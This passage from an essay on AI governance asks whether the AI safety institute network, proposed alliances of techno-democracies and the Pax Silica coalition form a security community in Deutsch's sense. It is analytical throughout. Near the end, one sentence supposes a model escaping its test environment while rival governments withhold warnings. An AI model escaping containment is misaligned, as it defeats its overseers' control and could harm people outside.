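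By the time members met in Seoul that summer, they had finished their first guidance document and individual institutes had taken on three of the five questions. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises their papers. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than the models inside them. France advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision a test should inform. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help someone build a weapon or break a safeguard. The institutes were responsive to one another in a small, professional way, naming their problems in February and writing answers within months.

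### What can be counted

Deutsch liked to count exchanges, but governments publish only some of what passes between the institutes.

| Exchange | On the public record | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| US-UK tests of unreleased models | Two joint reports from late 2024 | British biology results; any unpublished tests |
| Results and warnings | British results on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shared with the US in 2024 | How many others, how fast, and what Five Eyes channels carry |
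| Staff exchanges | Promises to explore them, US-UK and UK-Canada | How many people have moved, if any |
| Network cooperation | Three exercises, one guidance document, three members' papers | Most contact between meetings |
| Requests for help or access | The dispute of autumn 2026 | Ordinary requests, and how long the answers took |

The undisclosed exchanges would be the best evidence of responsiveness. A log of ordinary requests and reply times would show more than another ten joint publications. The number of public exchanges can also fall while the actual amount of exchange stays the same, which may be happening now that the American institute has stopped publishing. Two joint reports are too few for a meaningful index of relative acceptance, which measures how far exchanges exceed the level expected if the institutes had no preference among partners.

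There are enough scientific papers for the calculation, but heavy traffic is not a reliable sign of community. During the 2010s American researchers wrote more AI papers with colleagues in China than with colleagues in any other country. Both countries publish a great deal, so a researcher would need the number of joint papers for every pair of countries to tell whether this was a preference. Even a high score for the United States and China would not mean that they had stopped preparing for war with each other, and the 1957 book never treated heavy traffic as enough to establish a community.

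### Could professional ties explain it all?

The institutes may not need a security community to cooperate. They may do so for the same sort of reason as weather services, which have exchanged data for well over a century, including across the Iron Curtain, because forecasters need each other's measurements. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical government bodies without regulatory powers, and lists cooperation as one of their three core functions, alongside research and standards. Staff who do similar work and whose job includes working with foreign colleagues will probably cooperate whether or not their countries share any sense of community.

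This explains the Network's work well but its membership less well. Its members agree about error bars and test reports, which a competent statistician in any country could accept, and Singapore, which is not a North Atlantic democracy, has done as much of the joint testing as anyone. But a purely professional body would want China as a member, because Chinese developers build the best open-weight models. In 2024 there was a non-political reason to leave China out, since Araujo and colleagues found little government involvement in the Chinese AI Safety Network of the time. Chinese institutions formed a closer counterpart to the members' institutes in 2025, yet China is still not a member. Politics evidently limits who may join, although allies wary of a rival would exclude China just as a community of friends would.

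Professional ties explain even less about access to unreleased models. AISI's engineers were as skilled in late September as in August, and their American colleagues presumably had as much use for their work, but the White House stopped the exchange anyway. If the Telegraph is right, it took a minister to restart it. Professionals can share methods and public benchmarks across borders by themselves, but access to the most dangerous models depends on whether one government trusts another. In 2026 that trust did not prevent Britain from losing access, but it was enough to restore it.

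## Do proposals for an alliance of techno-democracies describe a security community?

Since 2020, several writers have proposed that a coalition of democracies coordinate its AI policy, or even build the most advanced systems together, which would go further than cooperation between institutes. Their language of shared values and trust resembles Deutsch's description of a security community. But most of them also have China in mind, and a coalition against an outside rival is an alliance, which can work without much trust. One way to distinguish an alliance from a security community is to ask what the members would still want to do together if the rival gave up on advanced AI.

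### Four proposals

The best-known proposal is *Uniting the Techno-Democracies*, a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* article by Jared Cohen, then at Google, and Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security. They proposed a "T-12" of democracies with strong technology sectors: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. It would start as an informal group that shared information, and could later coordinate policy on chips, telecoms networks and surveillance technology. Cohen and Fontaine thought authoritarian states were gaining ground because the democracies kept acting separately. Regular consultation would probably make the member governments more responsive to one another, but its main purpose was to help them compete with authoritarian states.

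The same year, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published a more detailed plan, *Agile Alliances*. It recommended ten initiatives under three headings: "defend", "network" and "project". The defensive ones include export controls meant to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. Under "network", allies would pool harmless data such as weather records, fund research together and exchange experts. Under "project", they would set international standards, including some for testing AI.

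CSET named six "optimal partners" for each of ten initiatives, with fifteen different partners in all. Britain and Japan each appear on nine of the lists, and Germany on eight. But Britain, Germany, France and Canada are missing from the list for chip controls, which consists of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands. For chip controls, a partner's place in the supply chain evidently mattered more than long-standing friendly relations with the United States.

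CSET also used 34 measures to score allies on their AI capability and their compatibility with American interests and values. It did not assess how compatible the United States was with the allies' interests and values, whereas Deutsch used "compatibility" to describe a mutual relationship.

Its survey came closer to that question. According to CSET, 80% of officials from "more than a dozen" allies and partners said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. Such direct evidence of confidence is rare in this field, but the sample was probably small. If it included one official from each of fifteen countries, 80% would be twelve people. The officials were also speaking for their governments to an American institution, and they answered in 2020 at the latest, long before Washington barred allied citizens from using American models. It would be worth repeating the question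 now.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the proposal closest to a pure alliance. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed an "entente" in which democracies would secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly and slow their adversaries by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to more and more countries in return for their support, until its adversaries concluded that they were better off accepting the same deal than continuing to compete. Amodei did not list the members or explain how they would settle disputes with each other. His company stood to gain from a policy of scaling up American AI quickly, although that does not make his argument wrong.

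The fourth proposal is for the allies to build frontier AI jointly. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that the United States, its allies and private companies form a partnership to train the largest models at shared, heavily guarded facilities. One reason is cost. Belfield estimated that, if trends continued, a frontier training run in 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people. Belfield also argues that a joint project could be more legitimate, secure and peaceful than one run by a technology giant or a single state.

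The partnership would start with a pilot and grow in stages, first absorbing the remaining projects and then seeking agreements with adversaries. Belfield also proposes an international agency to certify each country's AI regulation, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. Inspection would back this cooperation, as in Adler and Barnett's nascent stage.

| Proposal | Members | Main purpose | What would remain without a rival |
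|---|---|---|---|
| T-12 | Twelve named democracies | Advantage | Talks on standards and privacy |
| CSET | The United States and fifteen partners, in varying groups | Mixed | Most of the research, data sharing and standards |
| Entente | Unnamed democracies | Advantage | Sharing the benefits of AI |
| Allied partnership | The United States, unnamed allies and companies | Safe development, with control over chips | Most of the project |

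The last column involves some guesswork, but it separates the proposals better than their rhetoric does, since all four appeal to democratic values or legitimacy. Only CSET's networking initiatives and the allied partnership would give the members much to do together if they had no rival.

Even the partnership is not quite a security community in Deutsch's sense, because it assumes that its members are already at peace and asks them to share something valuable, which would severely test their trust. If Washington controlled the facilities, an American president could shut allied staff out, much as the White House kept new models from Britain's AISI in 2026. Allies with money and engineers inside the project would have more leverage than AISI had, but they would also lose more if they were shut out.

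### What "trusted" means

Governments discussing AI often mention "trusted" partners but rarely mention security communities. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US State Department presented projects with trusted partners on AI, minerals and advanced manufacturing. The G7 leaders had used the same phrase at Evian that month.

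In practice, a government that describes another as trusted mostly expects it not to let sensitive technology reach a hostile state, let a hostile company run a port or network that others depend on, or cut off supplies during a dispute.

The expectation about supplies most resembles Deutsch's dependable expectation of peaceful change. In both cases a country relies on a partner that could hurt it and plans on the assumption that the partner will not. A government that fully expects its supplier to keep delivering does not pay for a spare chip factory, just as one that fully expects its neighbour to stay peaceful does not fortify the border.

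Countries can stop trusting each other as suppliers without starting to fear war. In 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened its controls on exports of three chemicals that South Korean chipmakers needed. South Korea responded by funding domestic suppliers, but it did not prepare for a Japanese invasion. The two governments settled the export dispute in 2023.

Trust of this kind also tends to be one-sided. In Deutsch's account, members come to rely on one another, whereas "trusted partner" is usually a status that the stronger country grants and can take away. This status is valuable because the supply chain for AI chips is so concentrated. Belfield points out that many steps in making the chips can each be performed by only one to three companies, while the nuclear technologies under export control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. A government with influence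 over one of those few companies can shut other countries out of the supply chain almost by itself.

### The coalition that exists

Pax Silica is the nearest thing to a working alliance of techno-democracies. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains, from minerals to finished chips. IANS counted more than twenty supporting countries by June 2026, when Argentina joined. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece also joined, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish report based on the *Financial Times*.

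On 15 November 2026, ten of the participating governments signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the declaration commits them to protect sensitive technology whose theft or transfer could help a hostile actor, as well as infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. The signatories call themselves "aligned partners" and affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all".

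That last phrase, about watching for outside threats, could come from a defence pact. Most of the declaration is also about outside threats, with passages on economic coercion, hostile control and unfair trade practices. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the text does not name China. Still, it is hard to think of another country that fits all of these descriptions.

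The signatories also proposed five working groups, on pro-innovation policies, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Regular meetings could make the governments more responsive to each other. None of the groups is specifically about testing models for dangerous behaviour, although the security and resilience group could take that up.

It is too early to say how much will come of this. In March the State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the money Congress had approved or the department had spent. A planned system in Panama, the Silicon Highway, would use cryptography to verify shipments and speed up qualifying cargo. The system may help against smuggling, but it would work without trust, since customs officers would check the proof instead of relying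 on the shipper's word.

The coalition differs from the T-12 most obviously in its members. Seven of Cohen and Fontaine's twelve countries signed in San Francisco. The other three signatories were Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Qatar and the Emirates are monarchies whose rulers do not answer to an elected parliament, so commitment to democracy was not a condition of signing. Both have energy and a lot of money to invest, and Qatar is a large producer of helium, which chip factories need.

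Relations between some signatories are an even bigger obstacle to calling this group a security community. In 2017 the Emirates joined a blockade of Qatar that lasted more than three years. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, Qatar's capital, and fourteen months later Israel and Qatar signed the same declaration. The ten countries can still form a good supply-chain alliance, and several pairs, such as Britain and Australia, would never consider fighting each other, but the group as a whole fails Deutsch's definition.

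### Two lists in one week

Six days before the San Francisco meeting, Britain, Japan and seven other governments signed the Paris Declaration on testing frontier models and reporting incidents. The signatories also promise a public repository of test results that are safe to release, according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands.

| Signed | Governments |
|---|---|
| Both | Japan, United Kingdom |
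| Paris only (9 November) | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone |
| San Francisco only (15 November) | Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, United Arab Emirates, United States |

Only two of the seventeen governments are on both lists, but the membership does not divide neatly into a safety camp and a security camp. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June before signing in Paris. The United Arab Emirates signed in San Francisco and also signed the Finnish-led call for mandatory testing in September. The Paris list is not exclusively democratic either, since it includes Bahrain.

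The lists are therefore better evidence of what each group could agree on than of any one government's deeper values. The Paris signatories accept, at least on paper, that outsiders have a legitimate interest in how a country's developers behave. The San Francisco signatories agree that certain technologies need protection from outsiders, which a government can believe while rejecting any foreign say over its own companies. Although weak, the Paris text comes closer to Deutsch's condition because it deals with what the members owe one another.

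Britain and Japan evidently saw no contradiction in signing both, and there may not be one, since a government can guard chip designs while publishing test results. The two commitments would clash if a test revealed a danger that China's developers also needed to know about, because warning them might mean revealing sensitive details of how the model works.

### Does a closed group make rivalry worse?

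The day after the San Francisco signing, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles in the field, according to 第一财经's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026). The state newspaper commentary *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) more bluntly accused the signatories of "blockading the AI supply chain" and predicted higher costs and slower innovation.

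Beijing has obvious reasons to say this. It has also used supply chains as a weapon itself, notably in 2025, when it restricted exports of the rare earths that many high-technology products require. Its complaint about ideology also fits Pax Silica rather badly, since the group includes two Gulf monarchies.

The underlying objection still stands, because it does not depend on China's sincerity. Beijing can see measures that the allies consider defensive as an attempt to hold China back, and holding China back is part of the plan in CSET's chip controls and Amodei's entente. China then has more reason to build its own supply chain and institutions, and it is already recruiting members for one, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. People's Daily Online's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026) reports that in October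 2026 another spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, invited more countries to join this Chinese initiative.

Competition between the alliance and its rivals could seriously harm AI safety. The physicist Max Tegmark criticized Amodei's entente within days of its publication, arguing that nobody knew how to control the systems the coalition would be racing to build, so winning the race would not make the winner safe. A developer who fears falling behind has less time for testing, and rival governments have less reason to warn each other when a model escapes its test environment.

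The San Francisco Declaration seems to have done limited damage to relations between the US and China so far. When a reporter asked whether it would affect the coming meeting between the two countries' presidents, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication about the meeting. China would probably have said more if it regarded the declaration as a serious provocation.

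Defenders of a small coalition can reply that trust can start among a few governments that already know each other. They can agree on tests and incident-reporting rules much faster than the whole UN can, and then admit others. Belfield imagines an international agency growing out of the network of AI safety institutes in roughly this way. Western Europe is an encouraging precedent. Six countries pooled their coal and steel in 1951, and the community that grew from this now has 27 members, none of which expects to fight another.

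Deutsch's team found that integration grew around strong core states, which supports part of this reply. But the 1957 book rejects the popular belief that each success in building a political community makes the next one easier. That finding was about amalgamated communities, so it may not fully apply to pluralistic ones. The team also found that a foreign military threat had helped in some cases but was not essential, which gives reason to doubt that fear of China will turn partners into friends.

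The European precedent is also of limited help to an AI coalition that excludes its main rival, whose position would be closer to Russia's than to West Germany's. France and West Germany, the rivals whose next war people feared, both belonged to Europe's security community from the beginning. The community later spread to countries that wanted to join and were willing to change to do so, but it never spread to Russia.

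Pax Silica's rapid growth is weak evidence of spreading trust, because new members may simply want chips and investment. Governments can also join before their citizens support the idea. As the ten governments signed in San Francisco, tens of thousands of people in the Philippines were protesting against a planned Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest*).

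The coalition would need to include China as a partner in some shared work for trust to spread to it, such as a joint test of one open-weight model or a shared channel for reporting incidents. Amodei's plan offers China benefits once it has given up competing, and Belfield postpones agreements with adversaries until the allies have absorbed every other project. Beijing would then be negotiating with a coalition that had already won. It might well accept the coalition's terms, but it would have had little chance to learn whether the coalition could be trusted.
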